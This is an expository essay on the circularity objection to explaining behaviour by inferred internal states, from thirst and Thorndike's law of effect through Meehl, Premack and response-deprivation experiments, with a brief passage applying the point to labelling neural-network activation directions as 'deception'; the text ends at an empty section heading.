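# Explaining behaviour by internal variables inferred from it: the circularity objection in psychology and neural network interpretability

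## When an internal variable explains behaviour in a circle

Psychologists often explain what an animal or a person does by an internal variable, such as thirst, fear or intelligence, that can be higher or lower and that nobody observes directly. Some of these explanations face the circularity objection. For example, an observer might say that a rat drank from its water bottle because it was thirsty. If the only evidence of thirst is that the rat drank, the explanation is circular, because the thirst is inferred from the drinking it is meant to explain.

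This old complaint became a technical matter in American psychology in the 1930s and 1940s, when learning theorists such as Clark Hull, Edward Tolman and B. F. Skinner disagreed about what, if anything, a theory should put between an animal's situation and its response. It now also applies to research on artificial neural networks, where an investigator may explain a model's output by an internal state of "deception".

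The steps by which the explanation of the rat loses its content are these:

1. The rat drank. (The observer saw this.)
2. The rat was thirsty. (The observer inferred this from step 1.)
3. The rat drank because it was thirsty.
4. Step 1 was the only ground for the word "thirsty", so the word can mean no more than "in whatever state makes a rat drink". With the meaning in place of the word, step 3 becomes: the rat drank because it was in whatever state makes a rat drink.
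5. The only sign of that state is the drinking. As far as anyone can check, the rat drank because it drank.

Step 5 is looser than the others, because a state that causes drinking is not the same thing as drinking, but the explanation has still lost the part that an observer could test. It loses that part at step 4, and only if the observer means nothing else by "thirsty". If the observer also means that the rat has had no water for a day, the same substitution gives "the rat drank because it had had no water for a day". That claim might be false, and the person who fills the bottles could check it.

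Skinner argued that people invoke states such as thirst because the same animal in the same place does different things at different times. He wrote, "Where there is no variability, no state is needed." A rat, for example, does not always eat the food in front of it, so people explain the difference by its "hunger."

### Three faults that share a name

People call reasoning circular for at least three reasons, which Meehl distinguished in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950) while defending the principle that rewards strengthen the behaviour they follow.

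A circular definition explains a word using other words that depend on it, as in "thirst is what a thirsty animal has". The definition "thirst is the state that makes an animal drink" is not circular, since a person who had never met the word "thirst" could still understand "animal" and "drink". A circular definition can be fairly harmless. Logan's glossary of learning research in *The Basic Learning Processes* defines a response as any activity of an organism that obeys the principles of learning, although those principles are about responses. Logan admits the circle and keeps the definition because it avoids some awkward questions. For example, when a rat presses a bar it walks over, rears up, puts one or both paws on the bar, pushes, lets go and turns towards the food, and nobody can say exactly where the response begins and ends. Researchers count closures of the switch because doing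 so gives orderly results.

A circular proof takes its conclusion as a premise. Suppose someone claims that all drinking comes from thirst, and a critic points to a rat that has just drunk its fill and is drinking again. It would be circular to reply that the rat must have been thirsty because all drinking comes from thirst. Meehl knew of no responsible theorist who had tried to prove the principle of reward this way, and he pointed out that people on both sides of the dispute were still running experiments to test it.

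A circular explanation can be free of both defects, with clear words and no claim to prove anything, and still predict nothing beyond the observation from which it was inferred. The circularity objection to internal variables concerns this failure to predict anything further. Clearer definitions will not fix it, because the explanation needs a second fact beyond the original observation. Meehl described a closely related problem as a "peculiar pseudo-circularity". If a reward is by definition whatever strengthens behaviour, then the law that rewards strengthen behaviour seems to be true by definition and to have no factual content. Meehl thought that the law could avoid this problem.

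### The dormitive virtue of opium

The standard illustration is the mock medical exam at the end of Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). The examiners ask a candidate why opium puts people to sleep. The candidate replies in comic Latin that it has a *virtus dormitiva*, a "dormitive virtue" or power to cause sleep, and the examiners are delighted.

The candidate's answer has some content, because it attributes the patient's sleep to the opium. The patient might instead have fallen asleep because it was midnight, or because people who take a sleeping draught expect to sleep. The answer could therefore be wrong, and we could test it by giving one patient opium and another an identical-looking pill without it, telling neither which they received, and seeing who sleeps. If the power is a lasting property of the drug, a second dose from the same batch should also work. But the answer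 doesn't describe the opium in a way that would let a druggist tell a sleep-inducing sample from a useless one before somebody swallowed it. Chemists began to provide such a description in the early nineteenth century, when they isolated morphine.

The thirst explanation also has some content. "It drank because it was thirsty" places the cause in the rat, and that could be wrong. The bottle might contain sugar water, which a rat may drink without being short of fluid, and swapping it for plain water would expose the mistake. But "it drank because it was bored" and "it drank because it was anxious" also place the cause in the rat, and an observer who knows only that the rat drank has no reason to prefer one of these words to another. The objection is therefore too strong if it means that the explanation has no content, but it does hold against the particular word "thirsty", which was supposed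 to explain the drinking.

### Response-inferred and intervening constructs

A *construct* is a variable that nobody observes directly, which a theory introduces to explain observations. A *link* is a stated relation between a construct and one observable condition or response. Logan calls these links "anchoring definitions". For example, a theorist may propose that a flash of light starts a fading sensory trace inside an animal. The trace has meaning because the theorist links it to the flash, which anyone can measure. Logan adds that a term gains another kind of meaning from its relations with other terms, and that more of these relations make it more useful.

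Two terms describe the rat's problem more generally. A *response-inferred construct* is one whose value investigators know only from the response they use it to explain. An *intervening construct* is linked to both earlier conditions and later responses, so investigators can determine its value without looking at the response they want to explain.

A little algebra shows the difference. Let *R* be the amount the rat drinks and *T* its thirst. The theory holds that thirst produces drinking by some rule, *R* = *f*(*T*). The observer, who has seen only the drinking, works out the thirst from it by another rule, *T* = *g*(*R*). Put the second rule into the first:

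*R* = *f*(*g*(*R*))

To infer thirst from drinking is to run *f* backwards, so *g* undoes whatever *f* does and the right-hand side is simply *R*. The equation is true of a rat that drinks two millilitres, of a rat that drinks twenty and of a rat that ignores the bottle. No amount of drinking could count against it. Now let the observer fix the thirst from *H*, the number of hours since the rat last had water, by a rule *T* = *h*(*H*) settled in advance. The theory becomes

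*R* = *f*(*h*(*H*))

and a rat that barely drinks after twenty-four dry hours is a problem for it.

In an intermediate case, an observer infers thirst from how much a rat drinks and uses it to predict a different response, such as how often the rat will press a lever for water. The explanation is no longer circular because the prediction can fail, even though thirst still has not been linked to anything that happened beforehand. The strength of this test depends largely on how different the two responses are. For example, drinking in the second minute is hardly separate evidence from drinking in the first.

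Some constructs can either explain behaviour or merely restate it, depending on what an investigator has measured. Similarity between stimuli is one example. When a dog that has learned to salivate at one tone also salivates at another, the natural explanation is that the tones are similar. Logan notes that researchers can often measure similarity physically, by the pitch of tones or the colour of lights, but that the test is ultimately functional, meaning that events are similar if organisms respond to them similarly. If the investigator has measured the pitch of both tones, the claim that the dog responded to the second because it was like the first may be true or false. But the claim only repeats the result if the evidence for similarity is that this dog responded similarly to these two tones.

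Psychologists also used the phrase "response-inferred" in a related sense. Kenneth Spence, Hull's student and later collaborator, used it when he sorted psychological theories into four types, which New World Encyclopedia's *Kenneth Spence* lists. Some theories had "animistic conceptions", such as a soul or a libido that guides behaviour from within. Some were neurophysiological, like Ivan Pavlov's. Some used "response-inferred theoretical constructs", like those of the Gestalt psychologists, who studied how perception organises parts into wholes. The fourth type was the "intervening variable" theory of Hull and Tolman. Spence was classifying whole theories, whereas the definition given above classifies single constructs by whether they rest on the very response they explain.

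Other psychologists of the period treated inference from responses as a provisional step. In 1948 W. B. Webb proposed a two-part rule for emotion, which the psychologist James Hillman later quoted. Under this rule, a researcher may *infer* an emotion when an animal or person responds in ways that the existing concepts of habit and drive do not cover. The researcher may *define* the emotion only after finding a lawful relation between those responses and some measurable property of the stimulus that is present before or during the response.

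### Summaries and hidden entities

How much is claimed about a construct beyond its links is a separate question from whether it has links on both sides. Psychologists' vocabulary for the former comes from *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables* (MacCorquodale and Meehl, 1948). MacCorquodale and Meehl complained that their colleagues used the two terms in the title interchangeably, and explained the difference with two examples from physics.

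The electrical resistance of a wire is a way of stating what current will flow at what voltage. If 12 volts drive 3 amperes through a wire, its resistance is 12 divided by 3, or 4 ohms, and there is no further question of whether the resistance "really exists". Physicists believe in electrons because of instrument readings, but a statement about electrons means more than any collection of statements about readings. MacCorquodale and Meehl gave three criteria for distinguishing these two kinds of concept.

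- **Vocabulary.** Every word in a statement about resistance is definable, directly or by steps, in terms of things that people observe. A statement about a hypothetical entity contains other words, besides the entity's own name, for which this is not so.
- **Logic.** If the laws about volts and amperes hold, the statements about resistance are true, and if the laws fail, the statements fail with them: the laws are both necessary and sufficient. For a hypothetical entity they are only necessary. The example here is a gas. Assume that it consists of small particles obeying the laws of mechanics, add some simplifying assumptions about their size and elasticity, and it follows that at constant temperature pressure times volume is constant. The derivation does not run the other way. Pressure times volume could be constant and the particles a mistake.
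- **Arithmetic.** An investigator can get the amount of a summarising concept by grouping terms that are already in the empirical equation, as one gets resistance by dividing volts by amperes. No regrouping of pressure and volume yields the mass or speed of a molecule. MacCorquodale and Meehl were less confident of this criterion than of the other two, though they could think of no exceptions.

They proposed keeping the name *intervening variable* for concepts that pass all three tests and calling the rest *hypothetical constructs*. A hypothetical construct means more than the laws that support it, and they called this excess *surplus meaning*, a phrase from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

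"Thirst" can name either an intervening variable or a hypothetical construct. A psychologist who measures how drinking depends on hours without water, the saltiness of the food and the heat of the room may want a short name for the part of the resulting equation that concerns hours without water. If "thirst" is that name, the only question is whether it is convenient. (MacCorquodale and Meehl considered Hull's "habit strength", taken purely as an equation, a quantity of this sort.) If "thirst" means that certain brain cells are reacting to the concentration of the blood, the claim could be false even if every measurement of drinking was correct. MacCorquodale and Meehl concluded that a hypothetical construct has to meet a higher standard. It should be compatible with what is known in general, and especially with the findings of the science at the next level down.

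They did not think surplus meaning was a fault. Hull had written that a variable is safe to use when it is "securely anchored to observables on both sides", and they judged this too strict if it meant that the variable must reduce completely to the observations. Physics could not meet that standard, and neither could Hull's own theory, which supposed that faint internal responses anticipate a goal before the animal reaches it. The term *intervening construct*, as defined earlier, therefore covers more than the strict "intervening variable", despite the similar names. An intervening construct needs links on both sides, but its meaning may go well beyond what those links establish. Thirst qualifies as a label for part of an equation. It also qualifies as a state of cells in the brain, provided that its proponents say what raises it and what it does.

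Whether a construct has surplus meaning does not determine whether an explanation that uses it is circular. Suppose someone explains why 3 amperes flowed through a wire by saying that its resistance is 4 ohms. If the only evidence for the resistance is that same reading, the explanation is circular. But a resistance of 4 ohms also implies that 24 volts will drive 6 amperes through the wire, as long as it does not heat up, and that prediction could be wrong. The resistance is a pure summary, with no surplus meaning, yet it is not circular because it also applies to situations other than the one in which it was first measured. Conversely, suppose a theorist explains a rat's drinking by the pressure of a fluid in a reservoir in its head, but can gauge the pressure only by watching the rat drink. That explanation is circular even though the construct has plenty of surplus meaning.

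When a construct is inferred from several kinds of observation, the results must also agree. MacCorquodale and Meehl point out that physicists can measure an electric current by the silver it deposits, the swing of a needle or the hydrogen it separates out of water. These methods give the same answer, which is a fact about the world that no definition could guarantee. Hull's theory similarly made the speed of a response, its probability and its persistence after rewards stop all depend on a single internal quantity, so the three had to rise and fall together, apart from measurement error.

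In practice, the most common problem is that a term changes class partway through an argument, from a label to an explanation. MacCorquodale and Meehl's example is the psychoanalytic term libido, which may first appear as a general name for sexual needs. Later, writers describe it as flowing, being dammed up and turning into anxiety, and they use these properties to explain behaviour. MacCorquodale and Meehl objected that these claims are introduced without notice, as needed, and that nothing known about nervous tissue corresponds to a fluid under pressure. They did not object to libido being unobservable. Behaviour analysts have made the same criticism of one of their own standard terms, "response strength", which refers to how firmly established a piece of behaviour is. *On the "Strength" of Behavior* (2020) argues that the term has no apparent advantage over "probability" or "rate" as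 a description, yet writers often go on to use it as an explanation. For example, they might say that a pigeon has a strong response because it pecks often, then explain the frequent pecking by the strength of the response.

### Observing the inside does not settle the name

The circularity problem remains even though neuroscientists can partly observe what happens inside an animal. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist who studies emotion, claims that fear has no biological fingerprint. In *Mental inference fallacy*, from How Emotions Are Made, Barrett recalls that reviewers sometimes object that scientists have already found a circuit for fear. Barrett replies that they have found a circuit for freezing, the motionless crouch of a threatened animal. It is a fear circuit only if fear is defined as freezing, and that definition is "stipulated, not discovered". Researchers can record from the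 circuit and use the recording to predict freezing without circularity. The explanation becomes circular when they call the circuit's activity "fear" only because the animal froze, and then say that the animal froze because of fear. To justify the name, they would have to show that the same activity goes with other things that fear should involve, such as fleeing when there is an exit or later avoiding the place.

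The same problem arises with artificial neural networks, even though their internal states can be observed directly. A network that produces text is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, often thousands for each word or piece of a word, called the network's *activations*. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A *direction* is a vector in that space along which, according to some researcher, a property varies. To find how far the activations *a* lie along a direction *v*, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + …, which gives a single score. Anyone who can run the network can read the activations exactly, as often as they like, and can compute the score before the network has produced its answer. The score is therefore an observed quantity, and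 if a high score regularly comes before a false answer, it can be used to predict false answers. But the activations contain no label such as "deception" or "fear". A researcher gives the direction that name because the score was high for certain texts or before certain outputs, and those cases may have had other things in common, such as a criminal subject, a fictional setting, or a question to which the network had no good answer. If the false answers are the only ground for calling the direction "deception", then explaining them by deception is circular, in the same way as explaining drinking by a thirst inferred only from the drinking.

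## Reward defined by the learning it explains

Psychologists faced the same problem with reward. Unlike thirst, a reward such as food is usually easy to see and measure, but nobody can see its power to make an animal repeat what it has just done. If the only evidence of that power is that the animal repeated the action, then using the power to explain the repetition is circular.

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike formulated the *law of effect* partly from his studies of how animals solve problems. In his 1911 version, when satisfaction soon follows one of an animal's several responses to a situation, that response becomes more firmly connected with the situation, and the animal is more likely to make it next time. Discomfort weakens the connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the more the connection changes.

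This principle depends on what counts as satisfaction. Herbert Spencer and Alexander Bain, who had proposed similar principles in the nineteenth century, appealed openly to pleasure and pain. Thorndike wanted a criterion that an observer could check, so he defined a satisfying state of affairs, or "satisfier", as one that "the animal does nothing to avoid" and often acts to reach and keep. A discomforting state is one that the animal "avoids and abandons".

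These definitions mention no feelings, but Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, warned that a critic could restate them as "The animal does what it does because it does it". He conceded that this was probably not quite fair. His serious complaint was that experimenters can usually find out for certain whether something is satisfying only by running a learning experiment, and then they cannot use the satisfaction to explain that learning. Thorndike and his associates had made no real attempt to test separately whether something was satisfying. They assumed that hearing the word "Right" or winning a little money was.

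Thorndike's definition does allow a separate test. Before a rat ever enters a maze, an experimenter could put a dish of seeds in its cage and note whether the rat goes to it and stays. The learning theorist Ernest Hilgard concluded in 1948 that Thorndike's law was not circular, because Thorndike had defined satisfying states by what animals seek and avoid, not by what they learn. On that reading, Postman's complaint applies to Thorndike's practice but not to his definition. However, evidence of what an animal seeks is hard to separate from evidence of what it has learned, because an animal often has to learn the actions it uses to reach a satisfying state.

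Hilgard had earlier taken a stricter view. In a 1940 textbook that Meehl quotes, he and Donald Marquis wrote that nobody had an independent measure of the strength of a *reinforcement*, the technical word for a rewarding event. Its strength could be defined only by the amount of learning it produced, which is circular if the strength is then supposed to explain that amount. They saw a "partial escape from circularity" in the fact that a stimulus such as food, once found to reinforce in one situation, also reinforces in other situations and with other animals. The escape is only partial because success in a second maze is evidence that food reinforces, but not of how strongly it does so. The strength might differ from task to task, in which case an experimenter could not use a measurement from one task to predict the amount of learning in the next.

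### Meehl's answer

Meehl developed this answer to the circularity objection into a full argument. He argued that the definition of a reinforcer is not circular, since someone who has never heard of rewards can tell when a rat starts turning right more often. He also set aside the charge of circular proof, which left the suspicion that the law of effect is true by definition. Every response changes something, if only the sensations from the animal's own muscles. If the response then becomes more frequent, one of those changes must by definition have been a reinforcer, so no experiment could find learning without reinforcement.

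Meehl considered three ways to avoid the circularity by defining reinforcers without mentioning learning. A definition by pleasure would leave out people's unconscious motives, and experimenters could not apply it to animals. A definition by a shared physical property was not available because nobody had found such a property, and anyone looking for it would have to start from a list of things already known to reward. Clark Hull's proposal, that reinforcement is the reduction of a drive, depended on events in the nervous system that nobody could specify. Meehl therefore returned to defining reinforcers in terms of behaviour.

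He imagined a Martian scientist who has never felt a need or a satisfaction, except perhaps curiosity. The Martian watches a rat in a T-maze, an alley that ends in a choice between left and right. At first the rat turns each way about equally often, and after many runs it nearly always turns right. The Martian lists what happens after a right turn and not after a left one:

- the rat ends up nearer to a green wall;
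- it has twisted its body to the right;
- it is in a wooden box with knots in the wood;
- it is nearer to the North Pole;
- it is nearer to a dynamo on the other side of the campus;
- it comes upon a cup of sunflower seeds.

The Martian then varies these consequences with a series of rats. Within wide limits, changes to the first five make no difference. As long as there are seeds, the rats tend to go where the seeds are. If the Martian removes the seeds and puts nothing in their place, no preference develops. The Martian has learned all this without using the idea of a reward.

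On some days a trained rat loses its preference, and on those days it often leaves the seeds uneaten too. The best predictor of both is the time since its last meal. Meehl therefore included a feeding schedule, or its equivalent for water or a mate, in every statement about a reinforcer. He left open whether to posit an inner need linking the schedule to the behaviour.

The rest of the argument alternates between findings and definitions:

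1. *Finding.* If seeds follow a right turn, rats on this schedule turn right more often.
2. *Definition.* A *reinforcer* is a stimulus that strengthens at least one response in this way. The definition does not guarantee that any exist, just as a definition of "unicorn" does not guarantee unicorns.
3. *Definition.* A response is *learnable* if experience of any kind, as opposed to surgery, drugs or growth, can strengthen it. This makes no reference to reinforcement.
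4. *Finding.* Rats can learn to press levers, pull chains, roll marbles and gnaw through paper, and sunflower seeds strengthen all of these responses.
5. *Definition.* A reinforcer is *trans-situational* if it strengthens all the learnable responses of a species.
6. *The Weak Law of Effect.* All reinforcers are trans-situational.
7. *The Strong Law of Effect.* Every learned increase in the strength of a response involves a trans-situational reinforcer.

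Steps 2, 3 and 5 are stipulations, but any of the other four could be false. The Weak Law fails if seeds strengthen right turns but cannot strengthen some other response that rats can learn. The law requires only that seeds strengthen each learnable response to some degree. Meehl thought that few reinforcers, if any, would strengthen every response equally.

The word "learnable" could make the Weak Law empty again, because an experimenter whose seeds failed to strengthen a response might call the response unlearnable. Meehl therefore required that the response be "previously established" as learnable, for example by training it with something other than the seeds. He also allowed for competing behaviour. Cats can learn to carry things, but it would be almost impossible to teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room, put it in a box and come back for a food reward. This explanation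 for a failure is legitimate as long as the experimenter can identify the competing behaviour, here eating the liver.

The Strong Law is harder to test. In a design that Hugh Blodgett introduced, rats first ran a maze with no food at the end, and their errors dropped sharply once food appeared. Opponents of the law concluded that the rats had been learning the maze all along without reward. Meehl pointed out that the drop in errors did follow a reinforcement. Since the Strong Law specifies neither amounts nor times, the result doesn't contradict it, and Meehl admitted that the law would be difficult to refute in this form. That is a weakness, but it doesn't make the law true by definition.

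Some critics asked what use it is to know that reinforcers strengthen behaviour if the only way to identify a reinforcer is to see whether it strengthens behaviour. Meehl compared this way of defining a reinforcer to the physicist's definition of force as whatever accelerates a mass. Nobody could have worked out from the definition of force that a wire carrying a current would deflect a compass needle, and Hans Christian Ørsted had to discover it. Meehl had heard from a colleague about a similarly surprising result in preliminary experiments, where the click of an empty food dispenser strengthened the behaviour of rats that had never had a chance to associate the click with food.

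### How much one success predicts

Suppose an experimenter tests a food new to laboratory rats, such as dried banana. One rat in a T-maze turns right on 10 of its first 20 runs. The experimenter then puts banana at the end of the right arm, and soon the rat turns right on 19 runs out of 20. If nothing else changed, banana now counts as a reinforcer by Meehl's definition. Saying that this rat learned to turn right *because* banana is a reinforcer adds nothing to the record of its runs.

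The Weak Law turns the classification into predictions about other cases. Banana should also make rats press a lever, pull a chain and roll a marble. Four tasks and five rats give 20 combinations. The experimenter used one to classify the banana, which leaves 19 predictions, each of which could fail.

Nineteen successes would be weaker evidence than they seem, because the outcomes are not independent. If banana makes one hungry rat press a lever, it will probably do the same for the rat in the next cage. A sceptic might think that the first result was peculiar to that rat and that maze, and give every other combination an even chance. If the outcomes were independent, the probability of nineteen successes would then be (1/2)¹⁹, or about 1 in 524,000. A more cautious sceptic would count only the three new tasks, for which the probability is (1/2)³, or 1 in 8. More tasks would give better evidence,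 and so would tasks that differ more from one another.

With enough experience, an experimenter can also use a stimulus's properties to predict whether it will reinforce. Meehl's example was that all non-toxic substances containing sugar will reinforce organisms from rats to people. Someone who knows this can read the label on a new food and predict its effect before any animal has tasted it. Reinforcing power is then no longer a response-inferred construct, because it is linked to a condition that comes before the learning.

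Some of these predictions fail. A textbook chapter, *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition*, describes experiments in which Sara Shettleworth used food to reward hamsters for various natural actions. Food strengthened digging, rearing up and scraping with the front paws, but not face washing, scent marking or scratching with a hind leg. The results with food alone are not enough to tell whether the Weak Law is false. If some other reward can make hamsters wash their faces more, the results contradict the law. If nothing can, then face washing is not learnable and the results are consistent with the law.

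### Drinking in order to run

David Premack thought psychologists were wrong to look for a fixed set of reinforcing stimuli, such as food pellets or running wheels. In *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws*, Premack (1959) compared activities instead, such as eating or running. He first measured how often an animal engages in each activity when free to do so, which he called the activity's independent rate. His rule was that one activity will reinforce another if and only if the first has a higher independent rate.

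It follows that a reward should be able to increase eating, which is itself the standard reward. Premack tested this with the 33 children of a first-grade class. In a first 15-minute session, each child had free use of a pinball machine and a chocolate dispenser. Sixty-one per cent played more often than they ate, and Premack called these children "manipulators" and the rest "eaters". Three or four days later he made one activity depend on the other. Manipulators who had to eat a chocolate before each play ate an average of 25.5 more chocolates than in the first session. One child with an increase of 81 pulled that average up, but the median was still 19. Manipulators who could play freely, and had to play to eat, ate only 5 more. Among the eaters, those who had to play for their chocolate increased their plays by about 9, compared with 2 for those who could eat freely.

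The children fell into two groups by preference, but Premack produced both preferences in the same rats, as Eisenberger, Karpman and Trattner note in *What Is the Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Reinforcement* (1967). Premack describes the method in a later essay, *Reward and Punishment versus Freedom*. He attached a drinking tube to the side of a running wheel and timed how long the rat's tongue touched the water. The rats had plenty of food and water, and when both activities were freely available, they all spent more time running than drinking. Premack then locked the wheel so that a rat could release it only by licking for a set time. The rats drank three or four times as much as before, and returned to their old level when he removed the requirement. A blog post, *The secret* (2013), gives rough averages of about 250 seconds of running and 50 of drinking at the start, with drinking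 later rising above 100 seconds.

To reverse the relation, Premack kept the rats slightly short of water until they spent more time drinking than running. He then kept the wheel freely available but gave the rats water only if they ran, and they ran more than they had at the start. The open textbook chapter *A Closer Look at Reinforcement* gives an example in which a rat spent about 17% of its time drinking and 10% running, and drinking reinforced running.

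These increases need controls, because taking an activity away can change behaviour even when the animal has nothing to earn. In *Increased Eating in Rats Deprived of Running*, Premack and Premack gave 12 rats two weeks without a wheel, two weeks with one and two weeks without it again. The rats ate an average of 16.6 grams of food a day before they had the wheel, 14.5 while they had it and 18.5 after it was removed. An animal may also do more of an activity just to catch up on what it has missed. *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition* describes a six-group design that allows for this. Three groups went without water for a day and three without the wheel. Within each set, one group had to run to drink, one had to drink to run, and the third had free access to the activity it had missed, which showed how much catching up to expect. Rats increased one activity only when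 it earned them the one they had missed.

### What the reversal does to the Weak Law

The reversal alone does not refute Meehl, because he had tied each reinforcer to a schedule. In his terms, a wheel offered to a rat with plenty of water is a different combination from a wheel offered to a thirsty one. His account runs into difficulty when the level of deprivation stays the same and the animal can choose from three activities, A, B and C, ordered from highest to lowest independent rate. By Premack's rule, A reinforces B and C, and C reinforces neither of the others. Premack wrote that B "both is and is not a reinforcer", because it reinforces C but not A.

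His evidence in 1959 came from one Cebus monkey. In a free session, the monkey opened a small hinged door about 100 times and pressed a lever about 50 times. When it had to press the lever to open the door, it pressed about 120 times. When it had to open the door to press the lever, it opened the door only about 80 times, so lever pressing had not reinforced door opening. A later experiment added a crank that the monkeys used less than the lever. Lever pressing reinforced cranking but still did not reinforce door opening, though most of the support came from one animal.

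James Terhune, a graduate student of Premack's, obtained a similar result with mildly thirsty rats, which drank most readily, ran less readily and pressed a lever least. Whenever a rat pressed the lever, a motor turned the wheel and forced it to run, and in another part of the experiment the same thing happened whenever it drank. The rats pressed the lever more and drank less. At one level of thirst, then, running rewarded pressing and punished drinking. (Forced running may not be the same thing to a rat as a chance to run, which makes the comparison with the earlier experiments looser.)

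Taken strictly, then, the Weak Law is false, because running strengthened lever pressing but not drinking, even though rats can learn to do more of either. Meehl had said that exceptions would not be very serious if psychologists could specify them, and Premack's rule does. The rule also explains why the law seemed to hold. Most experimenters used hungry rats, which would rather eat than do almost anything else, so food seemed to reinforce everything. The law's failure also shows that it made an empirical claim, because no experiment with a monkey and a lever could have counted against a mere consequence of a definition.

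Premack's method also meets Postman's complaint, because the experimenter measures the two activities before making one depend on the other, and so can predict which will reinforce which before any learning takes place. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 7 Summary*, from a textbook on learning, credits the principle with rescuing Skinner's definition of a reinforcer from circularity. But as Premack pointed out, the principle does not explain why a rat runs more than it drinks.

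### When the less frequent activity is the reward

Premack's rule made definite predictions, so other investigators could show where it went wrong. Eisenberger and colleagues gave college students a wheel to turn and a bar to press. Most of them spent more time on the wheel. For the next five minutes the wheel was locked, and each press of the bar released it for ten seconds. By Premack's rule, all the students who preferred the wheel should have pressed more. Of those who had pressed little at first, 14 of 18 did so, compared with only 7 of 18 who had pressed a lot. Eisenberger and colleagues noticed that most of the students in this second group could get their usual amount of wheel turning without extra presses.

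They then reversed the arrangement, so that students had to make ten full turns of the wheel for each press of the bar. For 21 students, turning was the preferred activity and the new requirement would cut their pressing unless they turned more. Sixteen of the 21 turned the wheel more than before, and the median rose from 323 to 695 eighth-turns, so pressing, the less probable activity, had reinforced turning, the more probable one. The experimenters forbade eight comparable students to press the bar at all, and all eight turned the wheel less.

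The explanation they proposed, which later writers call *response deprivation*, depends on the terms of the exchange. Let *a* be the amount of the working activity that the animal performs when free, and *b* its free amount of the activity that it can earn. If *w* units of work earn *e* units of the other activity, then an animal that works no more than usual earns

*a* × *e*/*w*

If this is less than *b*, the animal is short of the second activity and should work more. Take a rat that freely runs for 250 seconds and drinks for 50:

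| Terms | What the usual amount of work earns | Free amount | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s of drinking earns 1 s of running | 50 s of running | 250 s | drinks more |
| 1 s of drinking earns 10 s of running | 500 s of running | 250 s | no increase |
| 10 s of running earns 1 s of drinking | 25 s of drinking | 50 s | runs more |

By Premack's rule, the rat should drink more on the first two sets of terms and should not run more on the third.

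Timberlake and Wozny (1979), in *Reversibility of reinforcement between eating and running by schedule changes*, tested this with nine rats, six of which completed every condition. They kept the rats at 90% of their normal weight and changed only how much of one activity earned access to the other. A rat that did no more than its usual amount of one activity would get a third of its usual amount of the other. Rats ran more when running earned food, and ate more when eating earned time in the wheel. In both cases they did more than in control sessions where access was equally reduced but could not be earned. Premack had reversed the relation by making rats thirsty, whereas Timberlake and Wozny reversed it without changing how hungry the rats were. Sawisch and Denny (1973), in *Reversing the reinforcement contingencies of eating and keypecking behaviors*, also found the effect in pigeons, which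 ate more free grain when eating gave them access to a key they had learned to peck.

According to Killeen (2014), in *Pavlov + Skinner = Premack*, Premack's rule can be saved if "probability" means the probability of an activity in the restricted situation. An animal kept from an activity is more likely to take it up when it gets the chance. But this could make the rule circular again, because the rule cannot fail if an investigator judges the probability only by how hard the animal works for the activity. The investigator needs another measure, and Premack suggested using the part of the activity's usual amount that the animal has not yet performed. Timberlake and Wozny tested that version too. It implied that the two activities would swap roles partway through a session. Since animals usually pause after a reinforcer, the rats should have started pausing after the other activity instead,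 but they paused after eating throughout the session.

### Whether other situations matter

According to a later argument, the law of effect is indeed not circular, but trans-situationality has no crucial bearing on the matter. The law is not circular by definition or by proof, whether or not reinforcers work in other situations. If a reinforcer does work in other situations, that is one of many grounds for applying the law to a particular case of learning. Anyone who still finds such an explanation circular is objecting to explaining events by general laws, an objection that applies to physics as much as to psychology.

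A reward does not have to work in a second situation to explain learning without circularity. Suppose sunflower seeds make rats turn right in one T-maze and have no effect on anything else they do. An experimenter runs ten rats with seeds in the right arm and ten without seeds, and only the rats with seeds come to prefer the right. When an eleventh rat finds seeds there and learns to turn right, the experimenter can explain this by the seeds without arguing in a circle, because the evidence about the seeds came from other rats. In a real experiment, Premack's lever was not trans-situational either, but he could say in advance which activities it would reinforce.

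If the experiment had used a single rat that had always found its seeds on the right, instead of twenty rats, the explanation would be circular, because its only support would be the learning it explains. This would be true even though the definition of "reinforcer" had not changed. Evidence from another situation would remove the circularity. If seeds had already made rats press levers, the experimenter would have a reason to call them a reinforcer that didn't depend on the maze. The later argument is therefore right that an explanation can do without trans-situationality, but it goes too far if it implies that evidence from other situations cannot remove circularity.

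Trans-situationality also affects how useful the word "reinforcer" is. In the imaginary world, calling seeds a reinforcer only means that they make rats turn right in that maze, so the experimenter could drop the word and still make the same predictions.

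## Hunger and thirst as causes of eating and drinking

Meehl tied each reinforcer to a feeding schedule and left open whether an inner need connects the schedule to the behaviour. Other learning theorists added such a need, which they called a *drive*, with hunger and thirst as the standard examples. An experimenter can set the hours without food or water in advance, so these drives do not have to be inferred from the behaviour they explain. The dispute was over whether the drive adds anything once the conditions are known.

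*Mediated Generalization and Stimulus Equivalence* describes how psychologists came to use internal variables in their explanations. In 1913 John B. Watson proposed that psychologists study relations between stimuli and responses. But no stimulus in the animal's or person's surroundings seemed to explain the results of some experiments, and many researchers began to add terms for what the organism itself contributed.

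Brown (1961), in *The Motivation of Behavior*, a textbook sympathetic to Hull, shows how a psychologist might avoid circularity when inferring an internal variable from behaviour. Three rats run down the same alley at different speeds. Since the alley is the same, the psychologist supposes that the rats differ in some "factor X". Explaining the speeds by X is "trivially circular" if the speeds are the only evidence for X. Then the psychologist learns that the fast rat last ate 48 hours ago, the middle one 24 hours ago and the slow one 4 hours ago, and can use those times to define X. Brown adds that X could also be defined by the rats' activity in a different cage, by a bodily measurement such as blood sugar, or by the strength of a stimulus, such as a puff of air at the eye.

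The name for X depends on where its values come from. If the rats had differed in how often they had practised the run, Brown would have called X a habit. A drive can be clearly defined and still be useless. Brown gives the example of defining the strength of a man's drive as the length of his nose. Nose length is easy to measure, but the definition would be useful only if long-nosed men behaved as if they were more motivated.

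### Tolman, Hull and the regrouped equation

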